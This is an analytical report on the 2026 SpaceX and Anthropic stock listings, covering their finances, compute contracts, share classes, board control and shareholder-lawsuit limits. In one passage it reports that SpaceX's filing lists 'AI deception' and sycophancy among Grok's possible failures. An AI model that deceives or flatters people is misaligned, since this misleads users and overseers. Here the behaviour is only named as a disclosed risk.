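SpaceX sold 555,555,555 new shares to the public at $135 each, a price it confirmed on 11 June in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The sale raised $75 billion and valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, according to GovConWire's *SpaceX Raises $75B in Record Initial Public Offering*. The underwriters then used an option to buy another 83 million shares at the same price, which brought the total to about $86.2 billion before costs. SpaceX gave a "gross" figure of $85.7 billion in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), but its prospectus had given that as the amount left after costs. It was the most any company had raised in a listing until Anthropic raised more in November.

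SpaceX shares opened at $150 on 12 June, reached $176.52 and closed at $160.95 (Space Foundation, 2026). By 4 August they were at $125.33 (Axios, *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*, 2026). SpaceX published its first results as a listed company that day, and the shares fell 11% even though revenue beat forecasts (The Next Web, *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*). They recovered in the autumn, then slid again to $127.44, about 6% below the offering price (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27*, 2026).

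Some of the pressure may have come from newly tradable shares. Most earlier investors had signed lock-ups, agreements not to sell for a set time. The first of these expired with the August results, and Fortune (2026) expected roughly 900 million more shares, a larger block than the whole offering, to become tradable with the third-quarter results. Musk cannot sell any of his shares until 2027, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

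### Who pays for the AI spending

SpaceX divides its accounts into three segments. Space builds and launches rockets, Connectivity is mostly the Starlink satellite internet service, and AI includes Grok, X and the data centres. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They include xAI and X for periods before the mergers because Musk already controlled all three companies.

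| Segment | Operating result, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Operating result, first quarter 2026 | Capital spending, first quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | −0.7 | 3.8 | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| Connectivity | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| AI | −6.4 | 12.7 | −2.5 | 7.7 |

Without the AI segment, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025. With it, the company lost $2.6 billion.

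Starlink earned far too little in 2025 to fund the rest of SpaceX, although The Next Web calls it the cash machine that funds everything else. The Connectivity segment earned $7.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, and had about $3 billion left after its own capital spending. On the same measure, the Space segment needed $3.2 billion, enough to use up the whole surplus, and the AI segment needed another $14 billion. Investors and lenders made up the difference, supplying a net $26.4 billion that year. Starlink's main contribution to xAI was probably that its profits made SpaceX easier to lend to and invest in.

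AI spending kept rising after the listing, reaching $15.8 billion of the company's $18.4 billion total in the second quarter, according to ICTbusiness. The AI segment's operating loss shrank to $1.26 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

In the third quarter, SpaceX made its first operating profit as a listed company, $2.79 billion. Gerut reports that AI revenue nearly tripled from the previous quarter to $7.56 billion, passing Connectivity's $5.25 billion. Connectivity made $2.37 billion of the profit, so Space and AI together made about $0.4 billion. If Space was still losing money, the AI segment had become profitable. But capital spending was $19.6 billion, $5 billion more than the company's total revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026).

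Much of the new AI revenue comes from renting computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic. If SpaceX stopped training Grok over a safety concern, it could rent out those chips and lose much less money than a developer that had to leave its chips idle. But competitors would then use the chips, so the pause might do little to slow the industry. SpaceX also warns that some of its computing customers may have negative cash flow and need outside capital to pay their bills.

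### The debt and the leases that came with xAI

At the end of March 2026, SpaceX owed lenders $29.1 billion. X had brought in debt from the Twitter purchase, and xAI had borrowed another $5 billion in 2025, some of it at 12.5% interest. Debt covenants restrict SpaceX's dividends and some of its fundraising, and lenders can demand early repayment if SpaceX breaks them.

For now the lenders have little reason to intervene. After the offering SpaceX had about $100 billion in cash and marketable securities, according to Axios. That would cover five quarters of capital spending at the third-quarter rate, even if the business brought in no cash. But Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that annual capital spending will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and debt from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The 2025 debt figure matches SpaceX's total liabilities, which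 include unpaid bills and other obligations, so the forecast may cover more than loans.

xAI also leased chips from a fund set up by Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by Antonio Gracias, who sits on SpaceX's board. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds were putting $3.5 billion towards a $5.4 billion purchase of computing equipment, including Nvidia chips, which Valor's fund would lease to xAI. Nvidia had invested in the fund as well, which made this partly supplier financing. xAI got the chips without having to raise $5.4 billion, but it has to pay the rent whether or not Grok succeeds.

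SpaceX took on these leases when it bought xAI. If it wanted to return chips or renegotiate the rent during a pause, it would be bargaining with a firm run by Gracias, one of its directors. Nasdaq requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review such dealings. Gracias could stay out of the vote, but the other directors would still have to decide how hard to press him. SpaceX acknowledges in its risk factors that some directors may have conflicts of interest because of their ties to Musk or other large shareholders.

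The company also has multi-year take-or-pay contracts with cloud providers. Those bills would continue during a pause too, unless SpaceX found someone else to use the capacity.

### How Musk controls the company

SpaceX has two classes of ordinary shares. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. According to the prospectus, Musk would hold about 849 million Class A shares and 5.22 billion Class B shares after the offering. Those shares carry 53 billion of the 64.3 billion votes, or 82.4%, although they make up about 46% of all shares.

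Some of these votes come from 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which Musk can already vote but keeps only if SpaceX reaches certain goals. One billion of them depend on targets for the company's market value and on a Mars colony with at least a million inhabitants. The other 302 million depend on market-value targets and on data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Neither award depends on whether the company's models are safe. Without the restricted shares, Musk would still have about 78% of the votes.

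Class B holders elect a majority of the board as long as any Class B shares exist. Musk owns 91.6% of the class, so he can choose and remove those directors. All shareholders vote together on the remaining seats, and he decides those elections too, with 82.4% of the combined vote. The board could in principle dismiss Musk as chief executive, but he could remove the directors who tried.

Musk could sell most of his stake and still control the board. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so each sale by Musk would reduce the total number of Class B shares. Other people held about 477 million Class B shares at the time of the offering. If they kept them, Musk could outvote them and choose most of the directors with slightly more than 477 million Class B shares of his own, about 3.6% of the company's shares.

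Issuing new Class A shares barely weakens Musk's control. SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in Class A shares. At the offering price, this would take about 444 million new shares and reduce his voting power by roughly half a percentage point.

SpaceX is a controlled company and has said it will use the exemptions from Nasdaq's rules on independent directors. If its board sets up a committee to review model safety under the White House accord, the members will depend on Musk for their seats.

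SpaceX's charter also lets Musk own businesses that compete with it and take opportunities to them instead of to SpaceX. A shareholder who thought he was neglecting xAI or its safety for another of his companies would have little basis for complaint.

### Limits on shareholder lawsuits

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can sometimes sue. SpaceX made such lawsuits harder by moving its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. Two weeks earlier, a Delaware judge had cancelled Musk's $56 billion pay award at Tesla in a case brought by a shareholder who owned nine shares. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025.

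In 2025 Texas began letting listed companies set a minimum holding, of up to 3% of their shares, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted the 3% threshold within days. At SpaceX, 3% is about 395 million shares, which were worth roughly $50 billion at the late-November price and equal more than three-fifths of the shares it sold in the offering. By comparison, a shareholder with $2 million worth of Anthropic shares can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit.

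The Texas law also presumes that directors acted in good faith, and shareholders must prove fraud, intentional misconduct or something similarly serious. A suit like the one against Boeing's directors would be much harder to bring against SpaceX's board over Grok.

Investors can also sue over their own losses, for example if a prospectus misled them. SpaceX's bylaws require arbitration for some shareholder claims, and the company warns that this could limit the claims shareholders can pursue or make them more expensive. In arbitration, an arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury, usually in private and with little chance of appeal. Arbitration clauses often also ban class actions, so each investor has to bring a separate claim.

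For decades the SEC discouraged such arbitration clauses by refusing to let companies with them list on schedule. The investment firm Carlyle dropped one from its 2012 offering after SEC staff objected. In September 2025 the SEC announced that an arbitration clause would no longer affect its decision to declare a registration statement effective. It reasoned that federal securities laws do not override the Federal Arbitration Act, which generally makes arbitration agreements enforceable. It took no position on whether the clauses are good for investors, and it will still check that companies disclose them adequately.

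Caroline Crenshaw, the only commissioner who voted against the change, objected that it would leave many investors without a practical way to recover their losses. A 2025 Delaware law appears to bar companies incorporated there from requiring arbitration of these claims, which makes Texas more attractive to companies that want that requirement.

Someone who bought 100 shares in the offering had lost about $756 by late November, too little to justify hiring a lawyer even if the prospectus had been misleading. A class action for everyone who bought in the offering could seek up to $4.8 billion. A fund that bought five million shares would have lost about $38 million, enough to justify arbitration, so SpaceX would still face some claims.

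Supporters of arbitration argue that class actions mostly enrich lawyers, while the company's current shareholders pay for the settlement. They are partly right, because settlements typically recover only a small part of investors' losses. But lawsuits also make internal documents public. If SpaceX's engineers had warned managers about a dangerous model, a court case would be much more likely than an arbitration to reveal the warning. The SEC can still investigate and sue, whatever the bylaws require.

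### What SpaceX told investors about Grok and AI safety

SpaceX is fairly candid about Grok's existing problems. In its risk factors, the company names the "Spicy" mode of Grok's image generator and the "Unhinged" mode of Grok's voice assistant, and warns that they carry heightened risks of explicit content, misinformation and nonconsensual or exploitative imagery. It presents the modes as a way to give users more flexibility and control.

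SpaceX also discloses that authorities in the United States and abroad are investigating allegations that people used its AI products to create nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised content depicting children. It faces lawsuits over the same allegations, including proposed class actions. It reports an Irish inquiry into how Grok handles personal data, including children's, and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It says it has already lost access to certain markets because of regulatory action. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026.

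SpaceX warns that laws such as the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's law on frontier AI could raise its costs, delay or stop new systems, and force it to change or remove features, including the less constrained modes. Apple or Google could also suspend its apps from their stores. Local opponents have also challenged the gas turbines that power its data centres in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX says it has the necessary permits, but a court could still stop it from using the turbines.

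SpaceX's warnings about the models themselves are broader. The company lists "AI deception" and sycophancy among many possible problems, and says it may not find every failure before it happens. It also warns that third parties have used AI for cyberattacks and other harmful purposes, and that intruders could steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Governments might restrict or ban AI if the public comes to see it as very disruptive to society.

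The risk factors about the business do not discuss a model that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. In March 2024 Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would end humanity. SpaceX's lawyers could argue that he did not mean Grok in particular, but many investors would still consider his estimate important. SpaceX's investors learned much more about legal trouble over images than about this danger.

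SpaceX opens the section with a disclaimer of a kind that some lawyers now recommend. The company describes its disclosures as "beliefs and opinions" and says that any past events it mentions are only examples, which do not indicate whether similar events have happened. This leaves readers unsure whether a statement that Grok "may" do something means that it already has.

### Does founder control make a company safer?

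The best argument for Musk's control is that it lets him take losses that other chief executives could not. If he decided that a new Grok model was too dangerous to release, investors could not vote him out, and a hostile bidder could not buy the company while its share price was low. SpaceX spent years developing reusable rockets before they paid off, and impatient shareholders might have stopped that work. The company tells investors that it may fund long-term projects even when other uses of the money would pay off sooner.

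SpaceX's first months on the market suggest that Musk does have this freedom. The shares fell 11% after the August results, but SpaceX spent even more on equipment in the next quarter. Musk used his freedom to build faster, and his pay gives him no particular reason to slow down, because his restricted shares reward a higher market value and enormous computing capacity. He could also overrule staff who wanted to delay a model.

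Regulators can still put pressure on a company that its founder controls. In January 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools after regulators in several countries opened investigations. Shareholders could not have forced this change, and it came only after people had used the tools to cause harm. Founder control makes safety depend heavily on one person's judgement, and Musk kept the "Spicy" mode while his company was warning investors about it.

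Lenders, customers and app stores can still put pressure on Musk, mostly when a problem threatens their own money or reputation. The Federal Aviation Administration is a stronger check on SpaceX's rocket business. After several failed Starship tests, the company could not fly the rocket again until the agency determined that the problem did not endanger the public. No American agency has comparable power over the release of a new Grok model.

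## How Anthropic's listing pays for its computing contracts

Anthropic pays for compute with revenue from Claude, money from investors, and help from the companies that sell it chips and data-centre capacity. Unlike SpaceX, it has no satellite business to reassure lenders.

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold in little more than a year. The company raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). It raised another $30 billion in February 2026 at $380 billion, according to IG (2026), and $65 billion in May at $965 billion. Four days after announcing the May round, it disclosed that it had filed confidentially for a stock listing, and it filed publicly in October.

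Demand for the shares was strong. On 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*). The next day it priced a larger offering at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The amounts below are calculated from the share counts Anthropic gave when the sale closed.

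| Part of the sale | Shares (millions) | Amount (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Public offering | 980 | $81.3 |
| Underwriters' option to buy more | 147 | $12.2 |
| Private sale to seven companies | 313 | $26.0 |
| Total | 1,440 | $119.5 |

The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and the existing shareholders' portion of the proceeds, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). It gave up roughly 8% of the company in return.

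### Why the reported totals differ

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts are take-or-pay. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists minimums of $44.9 billion with Microsoft and $114.5 billion with Google, both running to 2033, and $110 billion with Amazon to 2036. Anthropic can end each contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

The October filing left the totals in its table of commitments blank, so reporters added up the contracts themselves and chose different ones.

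| Reported total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Future leases of computing capacity and infrastructure |
| $542–567 billion | Those leases, plus capacity on Google's chips due between 2028 and 2031 |
| About $750–800 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases, with or without the later Google chips |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, from the first amended filing |
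| $900.9 billion | The same measure in the filing of 10 November |

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) and other sources give the $417 billion figure, which leaves out most ordinary cloud purchases. Mowshowitz put commitments at roughly $800 billion. At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, $161.2 billion of equipment leases from Broadcom and $125 billion to $150 billion for the later Google chips add up to $761 billion to $786 billion, close to that estimate. The last two totals are the company's own and the most complete. Adding the smaller ones to them or to each other can count the same contract more than once.

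Even the full total of $895.4 billion overstates what Anthropic is certain to owe. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it includes about $213.8 billion that one side can already cancel or that depends on a condition not yet met, such as the supplier finding financing or a building. For example, Patience writes that Anthropic can cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline for a lease, and that up to $44.6 billion with another cloud company, Nscale, depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find.

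### How much revenue has to grow

Mowshowitz found in the October filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. The listing brings the total to about $248 billion, if spending since then has not reduced it much.

About $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the $70.7 billion, the remainder averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

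Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors gives its compute costs for the quarter as $9.86 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 15%. Those figures imply that its other costs were about $18 billion a year, not counting items that Anthropic excludes from the adjusted margin, such as donation matching.

To pay for its commitments and these other costs without touching its savings, Anthropic would need:

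- about $89 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027, or 31% more than the third-quarter rate
- about $135 billion a year from then until the end of 2030, or twice the third-quarter rate.

That is modest by Anthropic's recent standards, since revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone. Cape Fear Advisors projected revenue of $81.7 billion over the same first year if growth keeps slowing and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. The slower path would leave a gap of about $7 billion, which Anthropic could easily cover from savings. But the calculation makes two unlikely assumptions, that other costs stay flat and Anthropic signs no more contracts.

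If revenue instead stopped growing, Anthropic would have about $50 billion a year to spend on compute, or $211 billion by the end of 2030, against commitments of $451.6 billion. Covering the shortfall of about $241 billion would use up almost all of its cash. Without the listing, the cash would run out around the spring of 2029. If revenue fell by half, it would run out during 2029 even with the proceeds of the listing.

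The listing therefore protects Anthropic against several years of disappointing sales, but not against a collapse in prices. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. This plan's safety depends on how accurate the forecasts are, and Anthropic has signed very large contracts since then.

Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its sales in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who had violated its usage policy. Enforcing the policy fully would have cost it that income.

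### A large loss with cash coming in

About $72 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 came from revaluing its convertible notes, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

The notes were loans from Amazon. Zinner puts the amount still owed at $6.2 billion, interest-free, under agreements from 2023 and 2024. The notes had not fully converted into shares because that would have taken Amazon above a 12% limit on its ownership. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that by the end of September, Anthropic's accounts valued the notes at $130.5 billion. The other shareholders own a smaller part of the company because Amazon got its shares so cheaply.

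Notes converted into shares when Anthropic listed, so most of these losses should stop. The fourth-quarter accounts may contain one more, because the liability was about $71 a share at the end of September and raising it to the $83 offer price would add roughly $22 billion.

The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is a better guide to the business. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $2 billion of donation matching, which required no cash, and $5 billion of compute bought at short notice. Short-term capacity costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. Compute costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third.

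### How suppliers help pay

Suppliers had already promised some of the money raised in the private sale. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, on conditions that included revenue targets. Its purchase of about $10 billion of shares in November cut the remaining offer to $10 billion. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts towards that. So $12.5 billion of the $117 billion replaced funding the two companies had already promised. Anthropic still gained, because it now has that cash without having to meet revenue or delivery targets.

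Amazon did not take part in the private sale. It has offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's shares and Google held 13.4%, before counting the underwriters' extra shares. Amazon's holding is above the 12% limit, which it has the right to waive.

Broadcom's $42 billion offer lets an Anthropic subsidiary defer the quarterly fees on equipment it leases from Broadcom. The subsidiary can cover a fee by issuing a note, which is a promise to pay later. Rijo reports that the contract rules out any payment of cash to Anthropic. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". The full amount would cover about a quarter of the Broadcom leases. With $248 billion in hand, Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9%, but the offer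 would be valuable if sales fell and other lenders refused to lend.

Suppliers also help Anthropic by guaranteeing other borrowers' loans. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a special-purpose vehicle that is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It must then cover any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

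The largest part of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee and carries 8.5%. The unguaranteed lenders are also repaid last, which explains part of the gap, so Broadcom's guarantee lowers the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points. On $24 billion, that would save up to $660 million a year in interest.

Google does something similar for the buildings. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres that the company Fluidstack will rent and provide to Anthropic. Google has agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Google also received the right to buy shares in the developer.

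### Renting from a rival

Anthropic's most unusual supplier is SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude. In their first contract, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Further deals had raised the potential total to $120.5 billion by October. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent only slightly more than that on all its compute in the third quarter.

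The agreements' initial fixed terms end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore cut a very large expense quickly if sales disappointed or if it chose to slow down. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop this capacity first because it appears to cost more than the long-term alternatives.

SpaceX can leave just as easily. It could take the chips back to train Grok, or Elon Musk could decide to stop helping a competitor. Anthropic might not have replacement chips ready, since nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or cancellable contracts is due after September 2027.

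But SpaceX would lose a great deal of money. It reported that a "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic. That would be about two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue, and the contracts would be worth even more at full delivery. A sudden break looks unlikely while SpaceX is spending more than it earns, though Musk controls the company and could decide on one alone.

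### Leverage without votes

The suppliers' shares carry no vote on general matters, so their influence over Anthropic comes mainly from contracts and the shortage of chips. Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT. A company this short of capacity suffers quickly when a supplier delivers late or gives its own models priority.

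Suppliers also control some of the routes to customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude on their cloud platforms, and Anthropic pays cloud fees on nearly half of its sales, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). When any remaining old loans from Amazon to Anthropic fall due, Amazon can also recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under other contracts.

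The suppliers differ in how much they depend on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of each supplier's contract with Anthropic to that supplier's revenue. The contract equaled 1.5% of revenue at Amazon, 2.1% at Microsoft and 4.1% at Alphabet, but 39% at Broadcom and 63% at SpaceX. On sales alone, the three cloud companies could withstand a serious dispute with Anthropic, but Broadcom and SpaceX could not.

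Amazon's shareholding makes it more cautious about pressuring Anthropic than its sales to the company would suggest. Amazon valued its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it, so pressure that damaged Anthropic would damage Amazon too. Zinner also points out that these contract rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

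If suppliers used their leverage, they would probably push for growth. The known conditions on their money concern revenue, chip deliveries and computing capacity, and none is tied to making a model safer. The listing weakened this pressure considerably. The $27.5 billion that Google, Amazon and AMD have still to provide is small beside $248 billion in cash, so Anthropic could miss the targets and carry on, though the shortage of chips is harder to solve with money.

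### Does the money go round in circles?

Critics of AI financing argue that the same firms pass money between themselves and present it as growth. Google, for example, bought about $20 billion of Anthropic shares in 2026, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $110 billion on Google's cloud. Google's cash can return to it as sales, which make demand for its cloud look higher than it is. Campbell and Pau described Broadcom's guarantee as a risky way to boost demand for its chips.

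Financing from suppliers is too small to explain most of Anthropic's spending. Suppliers bought about $41 billion of its shares in 2026, counting the private sale and earlier purchases by Google and Amazon. They could provide about $69.5 billion more, mostly through Broadcom's offer to finance rent. The total, about $110.5 billion, is about 12% of Anthropic's commitments.

Customers already pay for the compute that Anthropic uses today. Kahn reported that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Some of those businesses also supply Anthropic's compute, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft use Claude themselves. But other customers' payments covered the compute bill in the third quarter unless these suppliers provided more than 40% of revenue. Sales through a supplier's cloud platform don't count toward that share, because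 the money comes from an outside customer.

The charge is more convincing as a warning about what happens if those customers leave. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, and a fall in Anthropic's value would reverse such gains and threaten Amazon's cloud sales. Broadcom might have to pay out on its guarantee just as orders for its chips fell. Each supplier would lose money as a seller and as an investor or guarantor at the same time, and would have less to lend when Anthropic most needed it.

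Smaller suppliers are already having trouble raising money. By November, unsecured bonds from the cloud company CoreWeave were yielding around 15%, and Nvidia was promising only "disciplined and selective" support for such firms. Anthropic's contract with Nscale is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue each year. Epoch AI had concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing, because investors had lent nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. But Broadcom or Google had partly guaranteed most of those loans. If lenders refuse to finance suppliers like CoreWeave and Nscale, Anthropic will owe less than $900.9 billion, but it will have less capacity to sell and will depend even more on Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

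## Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Investors and suppliers bought $119.5 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, but the shares gave them almost no influence over who runs the company. Two small groups choose the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. Seven co-founders choose the other three through a single share that gives them no claim on profits.

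### Five classes of shares

Shares normally combine votes with economic rights (claims on dividends and on the money from a sale of the company). Anthropic has separated the two. The table summarises the share classes in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The "general vote" covers most matters that shareholders decide, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holders |
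|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | Public investors, co-founders and other ordinary shareholders |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders |
| F (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | A company owned by the co-founders |
| N | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google |
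| T (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None | The LTBT |

The founders keep 50.1% of the vote however many shares Anthropic issues. New Class A shares dilute only the voting power of other Class A holders. The same is true if Amazon sells some of its stake to unrelated investors, because Class N shares generally convert to Class A in such a sale. At SpaceX, by contrast, each new block of shares slightly reduces Elon Musk's voting power.

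One reason for the founders' supervoting shares, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, is that the seven founders split their stake evenly and would otherwise have only a limited voice once the public owned stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own about 1.7 billion, or roughly 9% of the company.

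Many technology founders keep control in a similar way. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors have not usually lost money by giving up votes, though the founders of the most promising companies are also best able to insist on control.

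### Who fills the seven seats

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Trustees cannot order the company to delay a model, but they can elect directors who might delay it and replace any who refuse.

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ordinary shareholders elected two directors before the listing and preferred shareholders elected a third. The first two were chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and the third was the investor Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now fills all three seats, so the founders have gained control of the seat that preferred shareholders used to fill.

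The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan as directors. Its fourth seat was still vacant in early October, five months after Jay Kreps resigned. Zinner adds that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval were refused and the seat stayed empty, the trust and the founders would each have three directors.

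The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, so Nasdaq doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. But no founder sits on the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell.

### How the founders vote their share

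The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. The LLC votes as a majority of its members decides, so any four of the seven control 50.1% of the general vote. The Amodeis need two of the other five to agree with them.

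If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide the outcome. For example, if Class A holders back a candidate by 60% to 40%, the founders' votes also divide 60–40, and the candidate wins by that margin overall. With seven members, the founders can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains, but six members could tie at three each.

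The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the original seven founders for 90 days. Until then, control can become more concentrated as founders leave, because decisions require a majority of only those who remain. If three remained, two of them could decide how to cast 50.1% of the votes.

Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report. This claim is easier to accept when seven founders have to persuade one another than when only two remain.

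After the trust's share lapses, Class A holders will elect the three directors. The board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will face election in any year. Many companies once used this structure to slow hostile takeovers. An outsider could not win a majority of Anthropic's board while the trust keeps its share, so the longer terms would matter most if the trust had lost its power.

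### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, and each serves a one-year term that can be renewed without limit. The trustees can therefore drop a colleague within a year by not renewing the term. They must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so the founders can object in advance, but Zinner describes a right to notice, not a veto.

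Lichtenberg lists the four current trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help run GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads a think tank on national security, the Center for a New American Security, and used to advise Senator John McCain.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
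- Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

Anthropic's filing says that the trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four trustees became known through work in AI safety. The first trustees, in 2023, included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who left the following year. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

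This is a weakness, because trustees who cannot judge a technical argument themselves depend on Anthropic's managers or outside advisers. But Bernanke ran an institution whose job includes making decisions that politicians and markets dislike, and a trust that has to stand up to the founders also needs that experience.

### From the 2023 design to the listing

Anthropic created the Class T shares in 2023, at the close of a funding round. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it wanted directors who would properly balance profit and public benefit when its decisions could affect people far beyond the company. An ordinary board answers to shareholders, who have little reason to give up money to benefit strangers.

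The trust's power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by Anthropic's outside lawyers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two and then three as time passed or the company raised certain amounts of money. The trustees also had a right to advance notice of some major decisions. *Loops* found that by 2026 these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

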